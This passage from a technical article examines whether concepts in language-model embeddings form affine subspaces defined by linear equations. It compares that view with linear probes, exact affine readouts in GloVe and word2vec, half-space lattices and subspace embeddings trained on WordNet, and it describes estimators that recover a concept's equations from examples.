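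"Not" fails for a similar reason. The bird (2, 0, 3, 0) and the fish (0, 2, 3, 0) are not mammals, but the point halfway between them, (1, 1, 3, 0), is a mammal, so the non-mammals do not form an affine subspace. The orthogonal complement is a subspace, but it depends on angles, which a language model's training objective does not determine. Nesting, intersections, hulls and constraint rank do not have this problem, because invertible linear maps preserve them.

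### How much information the equations carry

We can also ask how much we learn about a vector z from the measurements Az. Exact measurements of continuous quantities would carry infinite information, so the question needs noise. Suppose z has a normal distribution with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, and each measurement has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, as in the main theorem of Rajendran and colleagues. The information about z is the entropy of the noisy measurements minus the entropy of the errors:

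½ log det(AΣAᵀ + σ²I) − ½ log det(σ²I) = ½ log det(I + AΣAᵀ/σ²).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. This is a calculation from the noise model, not a measurement on a network.

The matrix AΣAᵀ is the covariance of the measurements without their errors. If its eigenvalues are s₁, s₂ and so on, the information is the sum of ½ log(1 + sᵢ/σ²) over all of them. Exactly rank(A) of the eigenvalues are positive. When σ is small, each positive eigenvalue contributes log(1/σ) plus a constant, and the zero eigenvalues contribute nothing. The total therefore grows as rank(A) · log(1/σ).

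In the toy example, suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1, and σ = 0.1. The animal equation then carries 2.65 nats, and the two mammal equations together carry 5.30. Reducing σ to 0.01 adds 2.3 nats per equation.

Writing the animal equation twice leaves the rank at 1 but raises the information by about 0.35 nats, because averaging two noisy measurements of the same quantity halves the error variance. The gain is almost the same at σ = 0.01. A redundant equation can make the measurement somewhat more reliable, but it does not add another log(1/σ) to the information.

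Between a redundant equation and a fully independent one there are many intermediate cases. If AΣAᵀ has eigenvalues 2 and 0.01, the rank is 2. But at σ = 0.1, the second quantity varies no more than its error does. One reasonable way to count is the rate at which information grows with log(1/σ), which is

∑ᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + σ²).

This *effective rank* is about 1.5 at σ = 0.1 and 1.99 at σ = 0.01. Noisy data give only an effective rank, which depends on the noise, and anyone who estimates a concept from examples has to choose a cut-off.

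Changing the coordinates of the latent space doesn't change the information, because the changes to A and Σ cancel in AΣAᵀ. But doubling a row of A increases the information unless the noise doubles too, even though the rank stays the same. The amount of information therefore depends on conventions that don't affect the rank.

### When the rank misleads

The formula for the information does not contain b, so it gives the same value for common and rare valuations. The usual measure of specificity in a taxonomy, however, depends on frequency. *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* defines the *information content* of a concept c as −log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of encountering an instance of c. If the taxonomy has a single top category, that category has probability 1 and information content 0.

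This measure can order concepts differently from the constraint rank. Suppose redness and size are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, and we accept values within 0.1 of the target. About 8 per cent of objects have average redness, which gives an information content of 2.5 nats. Requiring average size as well raises it to 5.1 nats. But only about 0.09 per cent of objects have a redness of 3, so this single equation gives 7.0 nats, more than the other two equations together.

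If we made the tolerance small enough, the concept with two equations would become the rarer one, because each equation adds log(1/tolerance). But we have no reason to expect everyday concepts to be that precise.

An additional equation may also exclude no actual instances of a concept. If all the mammals in a collection happened to have x₄ = 0, adding this equation would raise the rank from 2 to 3 without removing any of them. The principle of 1662 therefore holds strictly for a concept's possible instances, which are the points of its subspace, but not for its actual ones.

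Concepts that are not nested may have no exact difference in specificity for the rank to measure. According to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017), a survey of ways to compare meanings, the specificity of two concepts cannot be compared exactly if neither is above the other in the taxonomy. Candy has 286 more equations than humans do in the embedding of Jameel and Schockaert, but this difference does not measure how much more specific candy is. The scale also depends on the embedding. In the construction of Nguyen and colleagues, even the most specific categories of WordNet would satisfy no more than 14 of a possible 768 equations.

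The learned subspace for a concept can even have fewer dimensions than the subspace for a narrower concept. Houses are buildings, so the building subspace should have at least as many dimensions as the house subspace, but Jameel and Schockaert found 136 dimensions for houses and 52 for buildings. Their data contained 2,762 houses and only 1,269 buildings, so more than half of the houses cannot have been labelled as buildings in training. The dimensions therefore reflect the labels in Wikidata as well as the meanings of the words.

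Exact nesting is also too strict for many everyday relations. Most people would say that being a dog strongly suggests being a pet, but some dogs are working dogs. A subspace for pets either contains a given dog or does not, and each independent direction adds one dimension whether it is needed to represent nearly all pets or only a few unusual ones.

Bankova and colleagues address this by replacing subspaces with weighted sums of projections. In their example, "pet" is 0.9 times the projection onto "cat" plus 0.1 times the projection onto "tarantula". If the two vectors are independent, they span a plane whatever the weights, so the dimension does not reflect that tarantulas are unusual pets. Their measure of entailment also includes an error term, which is small when one concept is almost contained in another. With subspaces, the inclusion would just fail.

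### Embeddings in which dimension stands for generality

Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, train embeddings in which every concept is a linear subspace, whose dimension is meant to be higher for broader concepts. All the subspaces pass through the origin, so every valuation is zero and concepts differ only in A. In a 128-dimensional space, a concept with 20 free directions satisfies 108 equations.

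The authors measure how far concept i lies inside concept j by

Tr(PᵢPⱼ) / Tr(Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the orthogonal projector onto the subspace of concept i and Tr, the *trace*, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of a projector equals the dimension of its subspace. If the subspace for "dog" is a plane inside a three-dimensional subspace for "animal", the score is 2/2 = 1 for "a dog is an animal" and 2/3 for "an animal is a dog".

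A dimension is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot change it gradually. Moreira and colleagues solve this by storing each concept as a matrix X whose columns span the subspace, and replacing the projector with

X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

A direction in which X has singular value s counts as s²/(s² + λ) of a dimension. With λ = 0.2, the value they used for WordNet, a singular value of 2 counts as 0.95 and a singular value of 0.2 as 0.17. They call the sum over all directions the effective rank. It has the same form as the effective rank of a set of noisy equations, with λ in place of σ², but it counts free directions instead of equations.

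They first trained subspaces for the nouns and verbs of WordNet. The training data were all pairs in which one word is above the other in the hierarchy, at any distance. Training increased the overlap Tr(PᵢPⱼ) of each such pair relative to 19 unconnected pairs. The overlap is symmetric, so this objective contains no information about which word of a pair is more general.

The effective rank nevertheless followed the WordNet hierarchy. Its rank correlation with a word's position in the hierarchy was 0.68 for nouns and 0.67 for verbs, compared with at most 0.60 and 0.57 for embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits trees. The effective rank rose at every step along the chain from "homo sapiens" up to "entity".

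This result supports the idea that dimension can express generality, but the training makes such a result likely. A general noun has many descendants, so it appears in many training pairs and its subspace has to overlap with many others. The subspace for "entity", at the top of the hierarchy, has to overlap with that of every noun. A subspace can do this most easily by having many dimensions, so the effective rank may mostly reflect the number of descendants.

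The subspaces also reproduced the hierarchy well. On a measure of how consistently related nouns rank above unrelated ones, they scored 98.6 out of 100, while ordinary 128-dimensional vectors scored 95.1 and the better of two hyperbolic embeddings scored 92.8. But the subspace method used a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, for each noun, while the ordinary vectors used 128 numbers and the hyperbolic embeddings used 10.

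A harder test is to predict relations that were missing from training. When trained on all the direct links and a tenth of the indirect ones, the subspaces achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.3, against 89.4 for the best earlier method. With half of the indirect links, the earlier method scored higher, with 97.0 against 95.5. On 2,163 noun pairs from the dataset HyperLex, the inclusion scores from WordNet had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgements of how far one noun is a kind of another, against 0.59 for the best earlier embedding in the comparison.

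Moreira and colleagues then trained a sentence encoder to output subspaces, using pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second. The effective rank increased from "A red car drives down the street" to "A vehicle is on the road" to "A vehicle". Accuracy was almost the same as for ordinary vectors, at 91.9 and 91.7 per cent.

The difference appeared when they combined sentences with "and" and "not", which the training had not covered. They combined subspaces by intersection and orthogonal complement, and vectors by averaging and subtraction. On 600 test pairs, they measured how often a true combination scored higher than a false one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. For combinations with "not", the subspaces reached 90 to 96 per cent and the vectors 49 to 69. Subtracting one sentence vector from another is a crude form of negation, so this choice may explain part of the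 gap.

The success of the orthogonal complement is consistent with the earlier objection to it, because the training objective here uses angles between subspaces directly and so gives them a meaning that a language model's softmax does not. The complement also turns a narrow concept into a broad one, as one would expect of negation. Its free directions are the row space of the original equations, so negating a concept with 20 free directions and 108 equations gives one with 108 free directions and 20 equations.

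Like Appapogu and colleagues, Moreira and colleagues use "rank" to mean the dimension of the subspace. A higher rank in their paper therefore means a broader concept, whereas a higher constraint rank means a narrower one.

Ordinary language models are not trained to tie a concept's dimension to its generality, and the dimension of their concepts is hard to determine. Appapogu and colleagues fitted affine subspaces with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 free directions to concepts such as animals and countries in Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google. They then steered the model with points from each subspace and scored the resulting text, partly on how many different animals or countries it mentioned. The scores were generally stable from 1 to 16 directions, with slight improvements for some concepts. This kind of test therefore cannot establish whether "animal" has one free direction or sixteen, or what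 its constraint rank is.

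## Equations compared with the thresholds of a linear probe

Researchers usually look for a concept in a network with a linear probe. A probe with weight vector w and threshold t separates a category from everything else if wᵀx > t for every member and wᵀx < t for every non-member. The equation wᵀx = b requires every member to have the same value, b, and lets non-members have any other value, higher or lower. Because members can have different values above a probe's threshold, a successful probe does not show that the concept's instances satisfy a linear equation.

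### Separating a category and fixing its value

Suppose the tile shop calls a tile "wide" if it is more than 50 centimetres across. It stocks four wide tiles, with width, height and thickness (60, 30, 1), (75, 60, 1), (90, 30, 2) and (60, 90, 2). All its other tiles are between 20 and 40 centimetres wide. The threshold width > 50 separates the two groups, but the wide tiles do not all have the same width. No other linear equation in the coordinates holds for all four either, because no plane contains all four points.

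Square tiles all satisfy the equation width − height = 0, but no linear probe can separate them from other tiles. A 30 × 30 tile is the average of a 20 × 40 tile and a 40 × 20 tile of the same thickness, so its score under any linear probe is the average of their scores. If both of those tiles score below the threshold, the square tile does too.

So neither claim implies the other. With few examples, it is also easy to find a threshold or an equation that fits. In d dimensions, any d points lie on some hyperplane, and for any division of d + 1 points in general position into two groups, some hyperplane separates the groups. We therefore need new examples to test whether a threshold or an equation captures the category.

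When the vectors are noisy, no equation holds exactly, so we compare how much wᵀx varies among the members with how much it varies overall. A probe's accuracy doesn't measure this. If wᵀx is between 10 and 1,000 for members and between −1,000 and −10 for non-members, a probe with a threshold of 0 is always right, even though the members' values span about half the range.

### When a probe finds the equation

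A probe can still find the normal vector of an equation when the two classes are two valuations of the same atomic concept. This follows from the Gaussian noise model, in which the examples with valuation b have density proportional to

p(z) exp(−(aᵀz − b)²/2σ²).

Let one class have valuation b₁ and the other b₀, with the same a and σ. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

[(aᵀz − b₀)² − (aᵀz − b₁)²]/2σ² + constant = ((b₁ − b₀)/σ²) aᵀz + another constant.

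The base density p(z) and the square of aᵀz both cancel. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that z belongs to the first class differ from this expression only by a constant that depends on the class sizes. A logistic probe models the log-odds as wᵀz plus a bias, so it can match them exactly with w = (b₁ − b₀)a/σ². Given enough data, its weight vector will be a multiple of a.

The probe's threshold and slope don't determine the valuations. Adding a second class of equal size, with valuation 0, to the earlier example of noisy selection (b = 2, σ = 0.5) gives log-odds of 8aᵀz − 6.4. The threshold is 0.8, halfway between the classes' average scores of 0 and 1.6. The slope of 8 doesn't determine the distance between the valuations either, because valuations 4 apart with σ² = 0.5 would produce the same slope.

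Because p(z) cancels, correlations in the original collection do not affect the ideal probe. Even if most dark red objects are cherries and most pale red ones are roses, the best weights ignore shape, provided that the collector selected the objects by colour alone. With limited data, however, a probe may also use shape. This risk is greater when σ is small, because the classes then hardly overlap and many directions separate the training examples perfectly, with nearly the same loss. The probe's loss may therefore determine an equation's normal vector less well when the equation holds more precisely.

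A probe also misses any equation that both classes satisfy with the same value. In the toy example, the log-odds of bird against mammal depend only on x₁ − x₂. The animal equation, x₁ + x₂ = 2, cancels, so a probe could find it only if trained to distinguish animals from non-animals.

The classes must also have the same noise. If σ differs between them, the squared terms no longer cancel and the log-odds are quadratic.

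### A concept against everything else

Many probes compare one category with a broad collection of other things. For a single equation, the log-ratio of the concept's density to that of the whole collection is

−(aᵀz − b)²/2σ² + constant.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* proves the corresponding formula for several atoms, with one such term per atom. The log-ratio is highest on the hyperplane and falls on both sides. A linear probe's score can only rise or only fall along a direction, so it cannot peak on the hyperplane. For example, if x₁ − x₂ is 0 for mammals, 2 for birds and −2 for fish, no single threshold on x₁ − x₂ separates mammals from both birds and fish.

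A threshold works much better when the valuation is extreme. If almost everything in the collection is less red than the dark red objects, the data lie on only one side of the peak, and "redder than t" approximates "dark red" well. A probe might succeed for "dark red" and fail for "medium red", even though both concepts have the same normal vector and their objects satisfy the equations equally well.

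*Learning Interpretable Concepts* uses a classifier with a quadratic last layer to avoid this problem. For each concept, a neural network learns to distinguish its examples from the base collection. If the network's outputs are h₁, h₂ and so on, the score is

α − ∑ₖ (βₖhₖ)² + ∑ₖ γₖhₖ.

The coefficients α, βₖ and γₖ are learned separately for each concept. The score is highest at hₖ = γₖ/(2βₖ²), which estimates the valuation on the network's scale. If the noise model holds, the constraint rank equals the number of independent directions in which the score has curvature. A linear probe's score has no curvature, so it cannot be used to find the rank.

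### Probes with more than two classes

A probe for K classes has a weight vector wᵢ for each class. Adding the same vector to all of them changes every score by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend on the weight vectors only through the differences wᵢ − wⱼ. Each difference is a linear combination of the K − 1 differences w₁ − w_K, …, w_{K−1} − w_K, so the differences span a subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions, however many dimensions the embedding space has.

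If the classes are valuations of one concept with matrix A and the same noise in every equation, the calculation for two classes gives

wᵢ − wⱼ = Aᵀ(bᵢ − bⱼ)/σ².

The differences therefore lie in the row space of A but may not span it. Mammals, birds and fish are three classes, so their differences could span two dimensions. In the toy example they span only one, along (1, −1, 0, 0), because the valuations differ only in x₁ − x₂.

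*Linear discriminant analysis* has the same limit. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines the method with the assumption that the classes have normal distributions with a common covariance matrix Σ. The log-odds between classes i and j, with means μᵢ and μⱼ, are then linear with weight vector Σ⁻¹(μᵢ − μⱼ), and the differences between K means span at most K − 1 dimensions.

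Such a direction can be a normal vector for one concept and a free direction for another. The vector (1, −1, 0, 0) is perpendicular to the mammal plane but lies within the animal hyperplane, where it separates mammals from birds. Appapogu and colleagues therefore take the leading singular vectors of a probe's weights as the free directions of a broader concept.

The directions a probe finds may not contain everything the network encodes about the classes. Naowarat and colleagues tested this on short biographies labelled with 2 genders and 28 professions, using vectors from the older language model BERT. A new probe trained on only the directions found by the first probe predicted gender and profession as well as a probe trained on the full vectors did. But a probe trained on the vectors with these directions removed could still recover much of the information.

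Such concepts do not necessarily have additional equations. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* treats truthfulness as a concept with more than one atom, citing an experiment in which one probe separated true from false answers and a second probe at right angles to the first was also very informative. Correlations can produce the same result. For example, if we remove redness from the vectors of dark red cherries and pale red roses, shape still predicts colour, although the concept has only one equation.

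### Exact readouts

*Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) studies a stronger requirement than a threshold or an equation alone. An *exact affine readout* of a predicate, such as "is a bird", is an affine function wᵀx + c that equals exactly 1 for every instance and 0 for every non-instance. The instances must therefore lie on one hyperplane and the non-instances on another parallel to it. The readout gives both an equation for the instances, wᵀx + c = 1, and a threshold at ½.

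Quigley considers a finite set of V entities whose vectors are the columns of a d × V matrix H. The truth matrix T has a row for each predicate and a column for each entity, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A readout of the predicate with truth row t has to satisfy

wᵀH + c**1** = t,

where **1** is a row of V ones. Suitable w and c exist exactly when t is a linear combination of the rows of H and the row of ones.

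If every predicate has a readout, the rows of H and the row of ones together span all the rows of [T; **1**], which is T with a row of ones added. There are d + 1 of these rows, so

d ≥ rank[T; **1**] − 1.

We can always attain this bound by choosing truth rows that, together with the row of ones, form a basis for the row space of [T; **1**], and using them as the vectors' coordinates.

The minimum is one higher, rank[T; **1**], if the readout must be strictly linear. Quigley's linear readouts return two numbers, (1, 0) for true and (0, 1) for false. These always add up to 1, so the row of ones must be a linear combination of the rows of H.

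The same criterion can be stated using relations between the entity vectors. Suppose c₁h₁ + … + c_V h_V = 0, with coefficients that add up to zero. Applying a readout to this equation gives c₁t₁ + … + c_V t_V = 0, so the truth values must satisfy the same relation. Affine readouts exist for the whole list of predicates exactly when each predicate's truth values satisfy every such relation. For strictly linear readouts, the coefficients of every linear dependence must also add up to zero.

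### Four people and two predicates

Quigley's main example has four people and the predicates "writes" and "is published". The first person writes and is published, the second only writes, the third is only published, and the fourth neither writes nor is published. The truth rows are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). With the row of ones, they make a matrix of rank 3, so affine readouts need two dimensions and linear readouts need three.

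In two dimensions, we can use the truth values as coordinates and put the people at (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The only dependence that both predicates and the row of ones allow, up to scaling, is

h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄ = 0.

This makes the four points a parallelogram, so the difference between a published and an unpublished writer, h₁ − h₂, equals the difference between a published and an unpublished non-writer, h₃ − h₄. Word embeddings are known for similar analogies, but Quigley does not attribute those to exact readouts, because the embeddings in the experiments had none.

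The concept "published writer" is true only of the first person. Its instances form an affine subspace, the point with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. But its truth row, (1, 0, 0, 0), has no exact readout, because applying one to the dependence would give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0. Combining two concepts with "and" puts their equations into one system. The combined concept's 0/1 indicator is the product x₁x₂, which is not an affine function.

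Other combinations of the two predicates separate the three requirements further:

| Predicate | Affine subspace with only its instances | Threshold | Exact affine readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | x₁ = 1 | x₁ > ½ | x₁ |
| Writes and is published | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | x₁ + x₂ > 1½ | None |
| Writes or is published | None | x₁ + x₂ > ½ | None |
| Exactly one of the two | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | None | None |

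Exact readouts can express "not", because if r is a readout of a predicate, 1 − r is a readout of its negation. A system can still compute "published writer" by multiplying the results of the two readouts. Or it can use a third dimension to move the first person out of the plane of the other three. The four people then no longer form a parallelogram, and every predicate on them has an affine readout.

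### GloVe and word2vec

Quigley tested whether ordinary training produces exact readouts in GloVe and word2vec, two older embeddings that give each word a single fixed vector of 300 numbers. One set of predicates came from the McRae feature norms, in which people listed properties of everyday things. A feature counted as true of a word if at least five participants mentioned it, and as false otherwise. The other set came from WordNet, each predicate being a category with 30 to 500 members.

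For each predicate, Quigley computed the best affine fit to the 0/1 truth values and its *defect*, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the truth row after subtracting the row's mean. The defect is 0 for an exact readout and 1 for a fit no better than a constant. Quigley also checked whether any hyperplane separated the instances from the non-instances, and repeated the check with random vectors.

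| Predicates and embedding | Words | Predicates | rank[T; **1**] | Median defect (lowest) | Separable | Separable with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, GloVe | 532 | 76 | 77 | 0.51 (0.25) | 76 | 76 |
| McRae, word2vec | 531 | 76 | 77 | 0.53 (0.25) | 76 | 76 |
| WordNet, GloVe | 6,271 | 171 | 166 | 0.89 (0.66) | 159 | 87 |
| WordNet, word2vec | 5,257 | 143 | 139 | 0.86 (0.54) | 136 | 80 |

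No predicate had an exact readout, although 300 dimensions would have been enough in every case. A defect of 0.89 means the best affine function accounts for only 21 per cent of the variance in the truth values, compared with the roughly 5 per cent it would account for with random vectors. The embeddings clearly encode some information about these categories, but far less than an exact readout requires.

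The separability of the McRae predicates is not evidence of anything, since random vectors did just as well. This is expected with about 530 words in 300 dimensions, because a hyperplane can usually split random points in any way until there are about twice as many points as dimensions. The WordNet result is more informative. Random vectors never separated a category with more than 63 members in the comparison with GloVe, or more than 61 in the comparison with word2vec. Among categories above these sizes, GloVe separated 62 of 74 and word2vec separated 53 of 60. "Urban area" was separable in both embeddings despite defects of 0.68 and 0.54, while "action" and "activity" were among those that were not separable.

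Quigley also fitted readouts to four-fifths of the words and tested them on the rest. The median error was between 0.85 and 0.93, where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. "Musical instrument" was the only predicate with an error below 0.5. Categories in the McRae norms had lower errors than attributes, and colour and size had the highest. Yet ordinary logistic probes ranked instances above non-instances about 95 per cent of the time on held-out words. Someone who looked only at the probes could easily conclude that the embeddings represent these predicates almost perfectly.

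These results do not rule out affine subspaces for the categories. An exact readout also requires all the non-instances to share a value, and there is little reason to expect lamps and rivers to have the same degree of birdness, so the instances alone could satisfy an equation even if the defect were large. But any WordNet category with 300 members or fewer lies on some hyperplane in 300 dimensions, so finding one would prove nothing unless it were also tested on new members.

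To find out whether exact readouts could coexist with the information in ordinary embeddings, Quigley trained new vectors for the same words. The training objective combined the error in reconstructing the original vectors from the new ones by a linear map with the error in reading out the truth values by affine functions. When all the weight was on the truth-value error, the readouts became exact to numerical precision at every tested dimension that met the theoretical minimum. Those dimensions were 80 and above for the McRae predicates, 200 and above for WordNet with GloVe's vocabulary, and 160 and above for WordNet with word2vec's.

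At 300 dimensions, vectors with exact linear readouts can keep 99.2 per cent of GloVe's variance and 98.5 per cent of word2vec's on the McRae words. On the WordNet words, they can keep 82.5 and 79.5 per cent. Training on both errors together gave results close to these. With 90 per cent of the weight on truth values, every McRae predicate had a defect below 0.05, and the vectors kept 99.3 per cent of the variance for GloVe and 98.5 per cent for word2vec. About three-quarters of the WordNet predicates had a defect below 0.05, and the vectors kept 86.7 and 82.8 per cent of the variance.

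A shortage of dimensions therefore does not explain why GloVe and word2vec lack exact readouts. But the new vectors were trained on every word and its truth values, so they could simply store the answers. The experiment does not show that a network could learn exact readouts that work for new words, or that training on text alone would produce them.

### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

If probes succeed where exact equations fail, concepts could be defined by inequalities instead. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction ℓ and a threshold τ. An object with vector v has the attribute when vᵀℓ ≥ τ, so the vectors of objects with the attribute lie in a *half-space*, one side of a hyperplane. A concept is a set of attributes, and its region is the intersection of their half-spaces.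 For example, the region for "bird of prey" might be where both "can fly" and "hunts" hold.

The logical structure comes from *formal concept analysis*, a mathematical theory that starts from a table of objects and their attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, provided that no other object has all of those attributes. Ordering these concepts by inclusion gives a *lattice*, in which any two concepts have a *meet*, the broadest concept contained in both, and a *join*, the narrowest concept that contains both. The meet requires the attributes of both concepts, and the join keeps only the attributes they share. Similarly, for affine subspaces, "and" combines the equations of both subspaces, and the hull keeps only the equations that hold on both.

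Xiong proves that directions and thresholds always produce such a lattice. Any table of objects and attributes produces one, even a table made from random directions, and Xiong notes in the proof that the theorem is a standard result once the table is fixed. Tests are needed to show whether the lattice matches human categories.

Xiong also shows that one can often remove the thresholds by moving the origin to a point c that satisfies ℓᵀc = τ for every attribute. Such a point exists whenever the attribute directions are linearly independent. These equations are linear, so the possible points c form an affine subspace. This subspace contains the borderline cases, which are exactly at the threshold for every attribute, whereas the subspace in the definition of Rajendran and colleagues contains the perfect instances of a concept.

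Xiong took five groups of concepts from WordNet and used GPT-4o to list attributes for each group and label which objects had them. The vector for each object came from the last layer of a language model, averaged over tokens and synonyms. Xiong estimated each attribute's direction with a form of linear discriminant analysis and set the threshold halfway between the average scores of objects with and without the attribute.

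One test was to predict the attributes of objects, and another was to predict which concepts are kinds of which others. For the second test, Xiong gave every concept a profile of its average scores on all the attributes. The score for "A is a kind of B" is high when A scores highly on the attributes that are strong in B. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, followed in brackets by those of a baseline built on average vectors.

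| Group | Objects | Attributes | F1 for attributes (baseline) | F1 for hierarchy (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 (63.7) | 77.1 (66.7) |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 (63.3) | 70.4 (63.8) |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 (68.1) | 75.4 (55.7) |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 (63.9) | 68.3 (59.1) |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 (68.4) | 69.6 (56.8) |

Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on attributes. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B gave broadly similar results, although Mistral's score for the plant hierarchy, 57.1, was below the baseline's 60.5. The thresholds recover much of the structure, but the match is far from perfect. The attribute labels came from another language model, so the first test partly measures how much two models agree.

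The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong ranked candidate words for 200 pairs of concepts in each group, and the correct meets and joins ranked higher than with either baseline. But some of the published examples are odd. The top candidates for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. The scoring rule may contribute to this, because it gives the meet the smaller of the two concepts' scores on each attribute and the join the larger. The definition suggests the opposite, since a meet should have the attributes of both concepts.

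### What equations and inequalities each gain and lose

A half-space allows the members of a category to differ. Robins and penguins can have very different scores for "bird" as long as both are above the threshold, whereas under an equation the difference would count as an error. The disadvantage is that a half-space has no upper limit, so a vector a thousand times further out than any real bird still counts as a bird, and under Xiong's soft version of membership it counts as a more certain one. An equation specifies a target value, so it can represent "medium red", for which a single threshold is not enough.

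With inequalities, dimension also no longer indicates how specific a concept is. An intersection of half-spaces usually has the full dimension d, however many half-spaces there are, so the only counterpart to the constraint rank is the number of attributes. A single attribute can carry at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, because it has only two values. An equation has no such limit, and the animal equation carried 2.65 nats at σ = 0.1.

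Exact readouts simplify logic because they output truth values that a system can combine directly. But they require all non-members to have the same value, and no predicate met this requirement in GloVe or word2vec.

If we allow for noise with a tolerance ε, the equation aᵀx = b becomes a pair of inequalities, b − ε ≤ aᵀx ≤ b + ε. The region between the two hyperplanes is an intersection of half-spaces. Unlike a single threshold, the pair also sets an upper limit on aᵀx. If a category has such a limit and examples outside the category lie beyond it, a classifier whose score can peak at an intermediate value of aᵀx should outperform a linear probe.

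Quigley's experiments included a classifier of this kind, a small neural network with 64 hidden units, which ranked held-out words no better than the logistic probe. So for most of these categories, the non-members probably lie mainly on one side of the members, which makes a threshold and an equation hard to tell apart.

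## Estimating a concept's equations from examples

We can test whether the members of a category share a value by collecting their vectors and looking for linear functions that hardly vary among them. This is more direct than using a probe.

### From examples to a system of equations

Suppose we have the vectors of n instances of a concept, such as a language model's activations at the last token of n sentences about mammals. The basic procedure has four steps:

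1. Compute the mean m of the vectors and subtract it from each of them.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S of the centred vectors. For a direction a of length 1, the variance of the instances along a is aᵀSa.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S and keep those with eigenvalues close to zero. The eigenvalues are the variances along the eigenvectors, so the instances hardly vary in these directions. They become the rows of A.
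4. Set b = Am.

The other eigenvectors are the free directions, and m is the offset.

A direction can have low variance across a concept's examples without being related to the concept. Suppose all the tiles in the shop are between 1 and 2 centimetres thick, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 centimetres. The square tiles are cut imperfectly, so their width − height has a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. The procedure would then choose the equation "thickness = 1.5" over "width − height = 0", although the first holds about as well for tiles that aren't square. Measuring thickness in millimetres would reverse the choice, because its standard deviation would become about 3.

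Language models have many directions along which activations vary little. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) finds that 30 principal components account for most of the variance of the residual stream in the six models it examines. Activations vary comparatively little along the thousands of remaining directions for any text, whether or not it is about mammals.

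The remedy is to compare the instances with a broad collection of inputs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole collection, we look for directions with a small variance ratio

ρ = aᵀSa / aᵀΣa.

If width − height has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres across the whole shop, its ratio is 0.25/400, or about 0.0006, while the ratio for thickness is about 1. The ratio stays the same if we change the units or make any other invertible linear change of coordinates. We find the best directions by solving Sa = ρΣa, which is equivalent to whitening the whole collection and then applying the basic procedure to the concept's instances.

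Under the Gaussian noise model, this recovers the right row space. If the whole collection has a normal distribution, the covariance of the selected examples satisfies S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + AᵀA/σ². Multiplying Sa = ρΣa by S⁻¹ and rearranging gives

(1 − ρ)a = (ρ/σ²) Aᵀ(AΣa).

The right-hand side is a combination of the rows of A, so every solution with ρ < 1 lies in the row space of A. These solutions have ratios σ²/(sᵢ + σ²), where the sᵢ are the positive eigenvalues of AΣAᵀ, and all other ratios are 1. The sum of 1 − ρ over all solutions is the effective rank of the noisy equations.

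The variance ratio can also be used to correct the estimated valuation. In the earlier example with b = 2 and σ = 0.5, the mean of the selected examples was only 1.6. The variance ratio was 0.2, and dividing 1.6 by 1 − 0.2 recovers the true value of 2. This correction assumes that the spread among the examples comes from sorting errors. If dark red objects really differ in redness, there is no single true value to recover.

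### What the common estimators find

Most estimators in use compute free directions instead of equations. Appapogu and colleagues compared five of them, fitting each one only to instances of the concept.

| Estimator | Input | Output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last principal components | Instances | Equations | Variance matters in absolute terms |
| Variance ratio | Instances and a broad collection | Equations | The collection is representative |
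| Leading principal components | Instances | Free directions | Meaningful variation is larger than noise |
| Factor analysis | Instances | Free directions and noise variances | Noise is independent across coordinates |
| Differences of class means | Instances labelled by subclass | Free directions | Variation within a subclass is irrelevant |
| Singular vectors of probe weights | Instances labelled by subclass | Directions that distinguish subclasses | Log-odds are linear |
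| Low-rank probe | Instances labelled by subclass | A few such directions | A few directions are enough |

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) keeps the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. *Factor analysis* models each vector as μ + Lz + ε, where z contains a few independent factors and ε is noise with a separate variance for each coordinate. If one coordinate varies a lot independently of the others, PCA may treat it as a free direction, while factor analysis can model the variation as noise.

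The other three estimators need labels for classes within the concept, such as "lion" and "eagle" within "animal". Appapogu and colleagues used 30 animals, which gave 435 pairwise differences between class means. They stacked these differences, which span at most 29 dimensions, in a matrix and took its leading singular vectors.

The probe is a classifier that distinguishes between the animals. Its bias cannot serve as an offset because it has one entry per class rather than one per coordinate of the embedding space. The low-rank probe factors the weight matrix into two thinner matrices and penalises their matching columns jointly to encourage a low-rank product. The five estimators scored similarly in steering tests, so those tests give little reason to prefer one.

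A subspace with 16 free directions in a d-dimensional embedding space is defined by d − 16 equations. The estimators use only animal examples, so their results don't show which of these equations are specific to animals and which hold for almost any text.

There is also a difference between the directions that separate class means and those that a probe finds. Under the Gaussian noise model, with the mean of the whole collection at zero, examples with valuation b have the mean

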